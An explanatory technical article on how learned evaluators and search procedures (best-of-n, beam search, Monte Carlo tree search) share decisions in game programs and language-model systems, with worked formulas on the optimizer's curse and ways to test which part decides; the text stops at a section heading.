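# Where judgment sits when a small learned evaluator guides a large search

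## The parts of the system and what each contributes

Many artificial intelligence systems produce a large number of candidates and keep the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. Go programs have worked in roughly this way for a decade. Developers now apply the design to large language models, because a model that fails a mathematics problem on its first attempt will often solve it within the next hundred. A 2025 Anthropic post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, describes three ways to choose among such attempts: a vote for the most common answer, a second language model that checks the work, or a learned scoring function. Only the last two use a model to make the choice.

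A system of this kind has three parts. A generator proposes candidates, and an evaluator, which is a learned model, gives each one a numerical score. The search procedure is ordinary program code that determines how many candidates to request, when to score them and how to use the scores. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for theorem proving that treats the three parts as interchangeable modules, so a user can replace the evaluator without changing the rest.

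One network can fill two of these roles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had a policy network (the name for the generator in game programs) and a separate value network (described in the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). KataGo, a later open-source program, has a single network with two outputs, one for promising moves and one for the likely winner. Wu trained the two outputs together (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Inspecting KataGo's evaluator therefore means inspecting most of its generator as well.

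### One query from start to finish

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) applies a simple version of the design to school and competition mathematics. One of its generators is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). For each problem, the generator writes eight solutions, which differ because each token involves a random draw. An evaluator of about 2 million parameters then reads the internal activations that the generator produced at the end of each reasoning step, and outputs one number per solution. The search code compares the eight numbers and returns only the solution with the largest.

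The generator produced eight solutions, and the evaluator determined which one was returned. If none of the eight was right, no evaluator could have helped.

### Kinds of evaluator and how developers train them

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. To train one for mathematics, developers sample many solutions to each problem, compare the final answers with an answer key and label every solution right or wrong. Li and Zhu took each pair of a correct solution *i* and an incorrect solution *j* to the same problem, with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, and adjusted the evaluator to make the average of this quantity small:

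$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The training loss is close to zero when the correct solution scores far above the incorrect one, and it grows when the incorrect one scores higher. This training rewards only the order of scores within a problem, so a score of 3 on two different problems need not mean the same chance of being right. For qualities without an answer key, such as helpfulness, the labels typically come from people's preferences between answers.

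A process reward model scores each step of a solution. At step *t* it takes the question and the first *t* steps and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards 1 for sound steps and towards 0 for faulty ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes where the step labels come from. Human annotators produced the early labels by checking solutions line by line, which is accurate but slow. Later projects used formal proof tools or automated tree search instead, which scales much better, but the evaluator can learn the automatic checker's errors.

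A value model predicts the final outcome from an unfinished state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one without step labels. For each problem, they collected 14 solutions from models of four sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from each cut. This produced 56 completions per problem, each correct, incorrect or too long to finish. The value model learned to predict that result from the partial text, so its output estimates how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed from that point. A partial answer that a stronger generator could complete may still get a low value.

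In Go, the label for a position is who won the game it came from. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a critic for coding agents that learned from whether the finished code passed its unit tests, with that result carried back through every step of the attempt. Using the critic to choose among five attempts, instead of taking a single one, raised the agent's success rate on a benchmark of software problems from 60.6% to 66.4%.

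The terms "process reward model" and "value model" overlap in practice. Some developers label a step by sampling completions from it and checking how they end. Wang and colleagues class a process reward model trained on such labels as a step-level value model, so it helps to ask a vendor how the labels were made before relying on the name.

The fourth kind, a model judge, is a general language model instructed to assess the candidate. A typical instruction, from *ScalePRM* (2025), is "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score can be the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Akbudak and colleagues' library also lets a judge score candidates on a fixed scale or compare them two at a time in a knockout tournament. A judge can work without further training, though many developers train one to write a critique before giving its verdict.

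### Three ways to search

In best-of-*n*, the procedure from the example above, the generator draws *n* complete answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the code returns the answer with the highest score. The scores are used only at the end, where they alone determine the choice.

Beam search brings the number in earlier. Suppose the budget is four samples at a time and the procedure keeps two.

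1. The generator writes four openings.
2. The evaluator scores them, and the code deletes the two with the lowest scores.
3. The generator extends each survivor in two different ways, which makes four again.
4. Scoring and deletion repeat until the answers are complete, and a final rule picks one of them.

Wang and colleagues scored blocks of 4,096 tokens. To choose the final answer, they added up the scores of matching answers and took the answer with the highest total, which worked much better than taking the single top scorer. The search never restores a deleted opening, so an evaluator that undervalues a slow but sound opening removes every answer that would have followed from it.

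Monte Carlo tree search keeps alternatives available for longer. It builds a tree whose root is the current position (or the bare question) and whose branches are possible continuations. In each of many cycles, the program starts at the root and chooses one branch at each fork until it reaches a position it has not examined before. It adds that position to the tree, and the evaluator gives it a value. The program then averages this value into the record of every branch along the path, so the next cycle uses the updated averages.

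The choice at each fork follows a selection rule called PUCT. Wu's version, in slightly simpler notation, is:

$$\text{total}(c) = V(c) + k \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + N(c)}$$

The program takes the branch *c* with the largest total. The symbols have these meanings:

- $V(c)$ is the average of the evaluator's values for all positions examined so far beneath branch *c*, from the point of view of the player who is choosing.
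- $P(c)$ is the prior, the probability that the generator gives to that branch before any search.
- $N(c)$ is the number of earlier walks that went through *c*.
- $T$ is the number of earlier walks through all branches at the fork taken together.
- $k$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores; KataGo uses 1.1.

In an invented example, a fork has two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a prior of 0.9 and 61 walks behind it. Move B has an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.1 and 3 walks. The rule gives A about 0.68 and B 0.72, so the next walk tries B, mainly because B has had so few walks. The evaluator's rating of the new position then determines which move the search tries next. If the rating is 0.1, B's average drops to 0.40, its total falls to about 0.58 and the search goes back to A. If the rating is 0.9, B's total rises to about 0.78 and B gets another walk.

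The generator's influence is strongest on the least-visited branches, since the second term shrinks as $N(c)$ grows. Wu also notes that if $V$ were the same for every branch, the walks would spread roughly in proportion to $P$. The generator's preferences therefore guide the search when the evaluator cannot distinguish between moves. Some systems omit the prior. Akbudak and colleagues use an older rule, UCT, whose second term is $c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s_i)}$, where $N(s)$ counts the visits to the fork, $N(s_i)$ counts those to the branch, and $c$ again sets the amount of exploration. Under that rule, the generator affects the search only through the branches it proposes.

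When the search budget runs out, the program must choose a move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave their program MuZero 800 walks per move in board games, and it chose among the moves according to how many walks each had received. The evaluator's number therefore affects the choice indirectly, by influencing how many walks each move receives. AlphaGo reduced the evaluator's influence further by taking half of each new position's value from the value network and half from playing the game out quickly to its end.

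### Why the evaluator is often the small part

The evaluator runs once for every candidate, or once for every node of the tree, so its cost grows with the search. At the extreme, the developers of the chess engine Stockfish report that version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. Only a tiny network can keep that pace, and *Matilda* (2026) describes Stockfish's as a lightweight one that the engine updates incrementally as the pieces move. (Stockfish has no need of a learned generator in the sense used here, because the rules of chess supply the moves.)

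Language models search far fewer candidates, but each one is long. Scoring an answer takes considerably less compute than generating it because, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an evaluator can usually read the whole answer in one pass, while the generator has to run again for every token. A smaller evaluator reduces the compute for scoring further. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) first scored answers with 33 models of up to 72 billion parameters, then trained a single small model to reproduce the combined verdict. They put the small model's added compute at 0.57% of the compute used to generate the answers, which is also the ratio of its size to the generator's.

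| Work | Generator parameters | Evaluator parameters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhu | 1 to 14 billion | about 2 million | best of 8 |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 70 billion | 396 million | best of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | 1.5 billion | beam search, budgets of 64 to 256 answers |

Li and Zhu also tested a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, larger than several of their generators, and it kept an advantage over their small evaluator on the harder benchmarks. The small evaluator also owes much of its ability to the generator whose activations it reads. On a set of school problems, a version of similar size that saw only the text of the solutions ranked a correct one above an incorrect one about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 71% for the version with access to the activations. Inspecting the evaluator's two million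 parameters would therefore miss much of the relevant computation, which happens inside the far larger generator.

### A score in training and a score in search

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word "reward." In reinforcement learning, training uses the reward score to change the generator's weights, which also affects how it handles later problems. In search, the score guides work on the current problem without changing the weights.

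A process reward model used as an evaluator may wrongly give low scores to a valid method of proof. When it only guides a search, it removes that method from the current answer but leaves the generator just as likely to propose it again, so switching the evaluator off ends the problem. If its scores are instead used as a training reward, the generator learns to stop proposing the method, and deleting the evaluator afterwards does not undo this change.

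Many systems do both. KataGo's generator, its policy output, learns to predict how the search divided its walks among the moves. The evaluator's values shaped that division, so their errors can pass into the policy through the training data. MuZero learns its policy the same way. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still played Atari games well with a single walk, effectively without search, and they suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of searching. The policy could presumably absorb the search's mistakes in the same way.

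### The score and what the overseers want

These procedures compare scores, and the scores only estimate target quality, which is whatever the overseers actually want from a candidate. Measuring how far the scores differ from target quality requires a reference judge, a stronger or exact judge that stands in for target quality during a test. In mathematics, the answer key can serve as the reference judge.

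When Li and Zhu tested Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems, at least one of the eight candidate solutions was correct 87.1% of the time, but the evaluator picked a correct one only 56.8% of the time. On roughly three problems in ten, the system generated a right answer and returned a wrong one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. On a similar set of problems, they found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was right 78.0% of the time with its first answer. When they drew 100 answers per problem and let the reward model that led a popular benchmark for such models choose, accuracy rose only to 78.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 98.6%, so poor selection lost nearly all the possible gain from the extra 99 answers. More searching can even do harm, because past some point the evaluator's score may keep rising while target quality falls, which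 researchers call overoptimization.

A hypothetical system illustrates the arithmetic of such errors. Its generator has 8 billion parameters and draws *n* answers to every question. Its evaluator, an outcome reward model with 400 million parameters, scores them all, and the user receives the top scorer. If computation grows in proportion to parameters and both models process the same text, the evaluator does about 5% as much computation as the generator, whatever *n* is. Yet when *n* is 100, its scores eliminate 99 of the 100 answers to each question. This raises the question of whether the evaluator is the part to oversee, since its scores determine which answer the user receives.

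## Finding out which part makes the decision

To find out where judgment sits, a tester can replace one part, hold the rest fixed and check whether the system chooses a different candidate. Judgment rests in a part to the extent that replacing it changes the choice. Over *m* test questions, the measure is:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c_i \neq c_i']$$

Here $c_i$ is the candidate the original system returns for question *i*, and $c_i'$ is the one it returns after the replacement. The bracketed term is 1 if the candidates differ and 0 if they match.

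Generators sample at random, so two runs of an unchanged system often return different texts. A tester can save the candidates and reuse them, or run the unchanged system twice to see how much the choice varies by chance. In mathematics, comparing final answers also makes sense, since differently worded solutions may reach the same answer.

An evaluator can have a large influence on which answer is chosen without having good judgment. Suppose an evaluator gives random scores to 100 different answers, and a tester replaces it with another that also scores at random. The selected answer will change 99% of the time, although neither evaluator can tell a good answer from a bad one. The tester therefore also needs to measure how much the replacement changes target quality, according to a reference judge.

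There are four replacements to try, roughly in order of effort:

1. Remove the search, so that the generator's first choice goes straight to the user.
2. Swap the evaluator and keep the generator.
3. Swap the generator and keep the evaluator.
4. Cross two of these changes, which means running every combination of them.

### Removing the search

Removing the search from best-of-*n* means returning a single sampled answer. Removing it from tree search means playing the policy's most probable move.

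The best-known measurement comes from AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites 2017 data from its developers showing that the network was about 2,000 Elo points stronger with tree search than without. Elo is a rating scale on which a player who is *D* points weaker can expect to score $1/(1+10^{D/400})$ per game. For a 2,000-point gap, that is about one win in 100,000 games.

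The 2,000-point gap measures what the search and the value output contribute together. A program that simply plays the policy's top move uses neither, so the gap cannot be attributed to the value output alone.

The gain from more search also depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained MuZero with different amounts of search. In Go, it benefited from searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. Across 57 Atari games, the average score rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 walks per move. MuZero looks ahead using a model it learns of each game, and they suggest that this model was less accurate for the Atari games. Tests on different kinds of task may therefore locate the judgment in different parts of the system, so an overseer should test the system on the tasks it will face.

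Removing the search from a trained system doesn't show how much search helped during training. In experiments on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, researchers trained several networks with different amounts of search per move, then tested them all with the same amount. The networks trained with more search scored higher. A policy that plays well without search may therefore still owe much of its skill to the search used in training.

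With language models, a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a reward model to choose among 100 answers, accuracy was barely higher than with the first answer alone. The reward model may have chosen an answer that matched the first on nearly every problem, or it may have replaced many wrong answers with right ones and almost as many right answers with wrong ones. Counting the changed answers would distinguish these cases.

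### Swapping the evaluator

Swapping the evaluator is the cleanest of the four replacements in best-of-*n*. The tester saves every candidate, scores them all again with a different evaluator and compares the two winners. Because the candidates are identical, any difference comes from the evaluator. The new evaluator might be a process reward model in place of perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model), or a reference judge.

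According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures, a perfect judge choosing from the same 100 answers per problem would have been 20.4 percentage points more accurate than the reward model. Accuracy cannot rise that much unless the returned answer changes on at least 20.4% of the problems, so by this rough calculation the evaluator's influence on that set was at least a fifth.

For beam search or tree search, the tester has to repeat the whole search instead of reusing saved candidates, because the evaluator's scores also determine which partial answers the generator extends. To separate this effect from the evaluator's effect on the final choice, the tester can change the evaluator only for the final choice in one test and only during the search in another.

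### Swapping the generator

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, compared two versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, at six different amounts of search. Leela has one 15-layer network with a policy output, which acts as the generator, and a value output. One version took the policy from the final layer, as usual. The other took it from the layer before that and left the value output unchanged.

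The experiment used chess puzzles with one clearly winning line, sorted into two groups. In 23,601 "solved" puzzles, the normal policy put the correct move first. In 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, some earlier layer had the solution but the final output put another move first. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the program played the correct first move, by the number of positions the search could examine.

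| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | layer before | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | layer before | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

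The 0% and 100% in the first column follow from how the puzzles were sorted, so the useful result is how quickly the gap between the policies closes as the search grows. On forgotten puzzles, swapping the policy changes the solve rate by 43.7 points when the program examines one position, by 8.1 points at 32 and by 0.2 at 2,048. With almost no search, the policy determines the move. With a lot of search, the program finds the same move under either policy, which requires the value output to be right. In a separate experiment with a search of several hundred positions, the program missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the value output wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost.

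When an overseer tests a system with a small search budget, the part that makes its decisions may therefore differ from the part that makes them at full budget. The puzzles probably exaggerate how far the policy's influence falls, because each has one move much better than the rest, and the policy matters most when moves have similar values.

In some systems, one part cannot be swapped without affecting the other. Li and Zhu's small evaluator takes its generator's internal activations as input, so a new generator would change that input and require retraining the evaluator.

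### When the two outputs of one network disagree

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that the policy and value outputs of a network such as Leela's often disagree about a position. They named this problem policy-value misalignment. In one of their Tic-Tac-Toe examples, the policy picks the winning move while the value output predicts a loss.

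They trace the cause to the training loss of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows:

$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted value *v* with the game's result *z*. The second compares the policy's probability *p* for each move *a* with $\pi$, the share of walks the search gave to that move. The third discourages large weights $\theta$. No term compares *v* with *p*, so training does not penalise the network when *v* and *p* contradict each other.

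To measure the disagreement, they turn the values into a rival set of move probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move *a*. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's usual move probabilities and $\pi_v$. The divergence is zero when the two sets match and grows as they separate.

The absolute size of this number is hard to interpret. Suppose a Connect Four position has seven legal moves, of which one wins and six lose, and every value is exactly right (1 for a win and −1 for a loss). The formula gives the winning move a probability of only 0.55. A policy that always plays this move then has a divergence of about 0.59, even though both outputs rank the same move first. Grupen and colleagues report an average of 0.975 for Connect Four on positions where the values were badly wrong, so part of that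 figure may come from the formula rather than from real disagreement.

Grupen and colleagues found stronger evidence by checking the values directly. Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough to examine every legal position, and the value output predicted the wrong winner in some of them even though the program played optimally. Good results with search therefore do not establish that the evaluator is sound. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. To find such positions in larger games, they made the program repeatedly play the move it considered least likely. In a 4×4 version of Tic-Tac-Toe, they found more than 10,000 endgame positions that three separately trained programs all misjudged.

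Comparing the outputs also requires care about which position each one describes. Sandmann and colleagues checked the value output at the starting position of Leela's forgotten puzzles, which is where the policy makes its choice. It gave an average winning chance of only 21.6%, so both outputs had missed the win. After the correct move, the average rose to 75.6%, and in 97.0% of the puzzles the value output rated this position above the one after the policy's preferred move. On its own, the 97.0% figure would look like misalignment between the outputs.

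The low starting value is unsurprising, because the value output learned to predict results under the program's own play, and the policy gave the winning move an average probability of only 16.9%. Searching one move ahead was usually enough to reveal the win, which helps explain why the program solved over half of these puzzles after examining just eight positions.

### Crossing training with evaluation

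A change to the search can help the program choose better during a game, and it can also improve the network by producing better training data. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects by switching the change on or off independently in training and testing.

The experiments used small AlphaZero-style programs built for Go and for Gomoku, a game in which the first player to line up five stones wins. The modified versions added hand-written tactical rules that identified urgent moves, such as blocking a line of four or rescuing stones that the opponent was about to capture. The rules acted only at the root of the search tree. "Soft" guidance raised the probability of the urgent moves, in Gomoku by a factor of up to about 11 before rescaling. "Forced" guidance removed all other moves whenever the rules found an urgent one.

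For each game, the researchers trained three versions from identical starting weights: one without guidance, one with soft guidance and one with forced guidance. They did this three times with different random seeds. They then tested how often each version played a correct move in positions that required a particular defence, using a separate program to determine which moves were correct. Every test used 32 walks of ordinary tree search, even when guidance was off.

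| Guidance in training | Guidance in the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft | off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Forced | off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| None | forced | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Forced | forced | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The second and third rows show that some of the skill remained after the guidance was removed. The tactical rules were inactive in those tests, so the improvement over the first row must come from the trained network. The near-perfect scores in the last two rows carry little information, because forced guidance leaves the program almost no incorrect moves to play.

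The usual way to report such a project would be to compare a program that never had the guidance with one that had it throughout. In Gomoku, that gives a gain of 86.2 points. To see where the gain comes from, let $R_{ab}$ be the share of correct moves, where *a* is 1 if training used forced guidance and *b* is 1 if the test used it. Then:

$$R_{11} - R_{00} = (R_{10} - R_{00}) + (R_{01} - R_{00}) + I$$

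$$I = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}$$

The first bracket is the gain that the network learned, and the second is the gain from guidance during the test. *I* is the interaction, which records how much the effect of one change depends on the other. With the Gomoku figures:

- Learned gain: 26.3 − 13.8 = 12.5 points (12.6 before rounding).
- Gain during the test: 100.0 − 13.8 = 86.2 points.
- Interaction: 100.0 − 26.3 − 100.0 + 13.8 = −12.5 points.

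The total improvement is 12.5 + 86.2 − 12.5 = 86.2 points. Without the interaction term of −12.5, the two gains would add up to 98.7 points.

An overseer cannot work out from the 86.2-point gain alone how much training contributed. If guidance is added to training first and then to the test, training contributes 12.5 points and the test adds 73.7. If guidance is added to the test first, the score is already 100% and training contributes nothing. A program that had learned the defence perfectly and no longer needed the rules would also go from 13.8% to 100%. The only way to distinguish these cases is to run the mixed combinations, with guidance in only training or only the test.

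The size of the interaction matters less than its existence. Both Gomoku programs score 100% with forced guidance, so the interaction must equal the learned gain with its sign reversed. The same 100% ceiling produces almost all of the −33.0-point interaction in Go.

The networks also learned a fairly narrow skill. In a separate Gomoku test with one random seed, the version trained with forced guidance correctly answered 17.3% of 271 positions of familiar kinds without help, while the unguided version answered none. On 1,500 positions with unfamiliar patterns, the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. With forced guidance switched on, every version solved 1,461 of these, so testing only the complete system would have suggested that the skill generalised very well.

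The experiment is a limited guide to larger systems. It measured one defensive skill and did not measure how often the programs won. The networks were small, and the Go version trained on only about 1,300 games, which explains its starting score of 0.6%. Li and colleagues also consider three random seeds too few to estimate the variation credibly.

A more important limit here is that the guidance was a set of fixed rules that changed the generator's probabilities, whereas most of the systems in question use a learned evaluator. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of the trained network's two outputs, policy and value. Guided training changed both the policy's targets and the games from which the value output learned, so some of the 12.5 points may come from the evaluator. Combining the policy from one version with the value output from another would help separate their effects.

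The design also applies to language models. Suppose a developer has trained a generator partly on an evaluator's scores and also uses that evaluator to choose among the generator's answers. The four combinations to test are the generator before and after that training, each with the evaluator choosing the answer and with the first answer returned. An outside overseer who has only the final generator can measure how much the system still depends on the evaluator to choose answers. Measuring what the evaluator contributed through training requires the earlier generator, so overseers should ask developers to keep it.

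### Look-ahead inside the network

Removing the search program leaves only the network, but the network may do a kind of search itself. The most recent evidence comes from Sandmann and colleagues' work on Leela, which builds on Jenner and colleagues' 2024 finding that the policy network represents future moves internally. In a single pass, without any tree search, information about the third move of a winning line travels back to the square of the first move.

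Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this information matters by cutting the one connection that carries it. They used forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was active and the correct move ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the connection removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases, while cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same component did so in only 9.8%. This is the same replacement test, applied to part of the network instead of part of the system.

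In these puzzles, the network found the winning move by looking ahead but then ranked a different move first. The winning move was often a sacrifice, and the late layers favoured safer play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A correct internal calculation can therefore have little influence on the final choice, just as an outer search can pass over a good candidate for a worse one.

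Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give a more detailed account of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network trained and played without any search program. They found that certain groups of its activations, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network builds its plan in four steps:

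1. It marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The path channels may also serve as a built-in evaluator. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their activations work much like estimates of how good each move is, since they determine which plan survives. Unlike the training reward, which slightly penalized every step, the activations do not record a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the target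 sooner, but the researchers made the network take the longer one.

Two other papers support this general view. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly with the position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that a Sokoban network's plans improved when it had extra time to compute before moving.

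The replacement test can therefore show how much the outer search contributes, but a system may still be searching without the outer search. AlphaGo Zero's 2,000-point gain, for example, came from adding tree search to a network that may already look ahead. Similarly, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers may try several approaches and drop all but one, and an evaluator given only the finished answer never scores the rest. This selection can happen even when the model is sampled only once. A tester can at least measure its effect by limiting the length of the reasoning and checking how often the answer changes.

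## Calculating how much evaluator error a search will select

Swapping the parts of a system can show that the evaluator decides which candidate wins. It does not show how much of the winner's score is error. An overseer can estimate that in advance from the number of candidates and the size of the evaluator's errors. For candidate *i*, write the score as

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i$$

where $Q_i$ is target quality and $E_i$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for every candidate. The winner's score will still be too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error happens to be positive.

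### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in a study of decision analysis, the practice of ranking options by their estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *w* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the candidate with the highest quality. Then:

$$S_w - Q_w \;\geq\; S_w - Q_b \;\geq\; S_b - Q_b$$

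The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate has higher quality than *b*, and the right-hand one holds because no candidate has a higher score than *w*. The errors do not affect which candidate is *b*, so the error in *b*'s score averages zero. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

The size of the inflation depends on *n*. Smith and Winkler calculated it for candidates of equal quality whose errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. With two candidates, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 times the standard deviation of the errors (their typical spread). With four the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. A common approximation for large *n* is

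$$\text{inflation} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

where σ is the error spread and log is the natural logarithm. The approximation runs high. It gives 2.35σ for 16 candidates and 3.72σ for 1,000, while the exact averages are 1.77σ and 3.24σ. Either way the growth is slow, and over 60 times as many candidates do not even double the inflation.

Equal quality is the worst case. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it often wins on merit, and the error in its score is then close to zero on average. Smith and Winkler also worked out the case of three candidates with qualities of −Δ, 0 and Δ and an error spread of 1:

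| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The 2006 paper printed much smaller inflation figures, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced them to a mistake in the simulation. The wrong figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

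The inflation is also smaller when candidates share errors. If an evaluator rates every answer to hard questions two points too low, this error cancels when the search compares answers to the same hard question. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that an evaluator whose scores strictly increase with true quality always picks the best candidate, however inaccurate the scores are. Only errors that change the order of the candidates can affect the choice.

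### Measuring how hard the search selects

Researchers usually describe the strength of best-of-*n* selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers the system returns and the answers its generator would give without selection. The standard formula is:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16 this gives 1.84 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and for *n* = 1,000 it gives 5.91.

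The formula follows from the winner's rank. When all the answers the generator might give are sorted by score, each has a position *u*, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner is at or below *u* only if all *n* candidates are, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's position has density $nu^{n-1}$. Without selection, the density would be 1 everywhere. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ for the winner. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

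This formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a generator with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-*n* can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. The formula is usually close for long answers, because they rarely repeat word for word, but it can be far off for yes/no questions or short labels.

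The formula has no term for the evaluator, so a good evaluator and a worthless one that gives each text a fixed arbitrary score produce the same KL at the same *n*. KL therefore measures how strongly the system selects, not whether the selection helps. It is also a poor way to compare different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach a similar result.

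### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.5.

Gao and colleagues give the formula for splitting that score into its parts. When both averages are zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score *s* is:

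$$E[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

Var is the variance, the square of the spread. With equal spreads, the fraction is one half, so the winning score of 2.5 consists of about 1.25 quality and 1.25 error. With 1,000 candidates, the score rises to about 4.6 and the quality to about 2.3.

The same calculation works for other error spreads:

| Error spread | Share of the score that is real | Score and quality, *n* = 16 | Score and quality, *n* = 1,000 |
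|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 and 1.77 | 3.24 and 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.97 and 1.58 | 3.62 and 2.90 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 and 1.25 | 4.58 and 2.29 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.95 and 0.79 | 7.25 and 1.45 |

In the table, the noisiest evaluator produces the highest winning scores but the worst answers. A higher top score after a developer changes the evaluator is therefore not evidence that the answers have improved. A more accurate evaluator can also make up for a much smaller search. Sixteen candidates with an error spread of 0.5 give higher quality (1.58) than 1,000 candidates with an error spread of 2 (1.45).

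An overseer who knows both spreads can correct the inflated number, in this example by halving it. The overseer can estimate the spreads by comparing scores with a reference judge's verdicts on a sample of candidates. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation. Ben-Haim notes that it removes the curse if the probabilities behind it are right, but objects that a decision-maker often has no good source for them. Halving every score also keeps the candidates in the same order, so the correction can change the winner only if the evaluator is noisier on some candidates than on others.

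### How many candidates a noisy evaluator can handle

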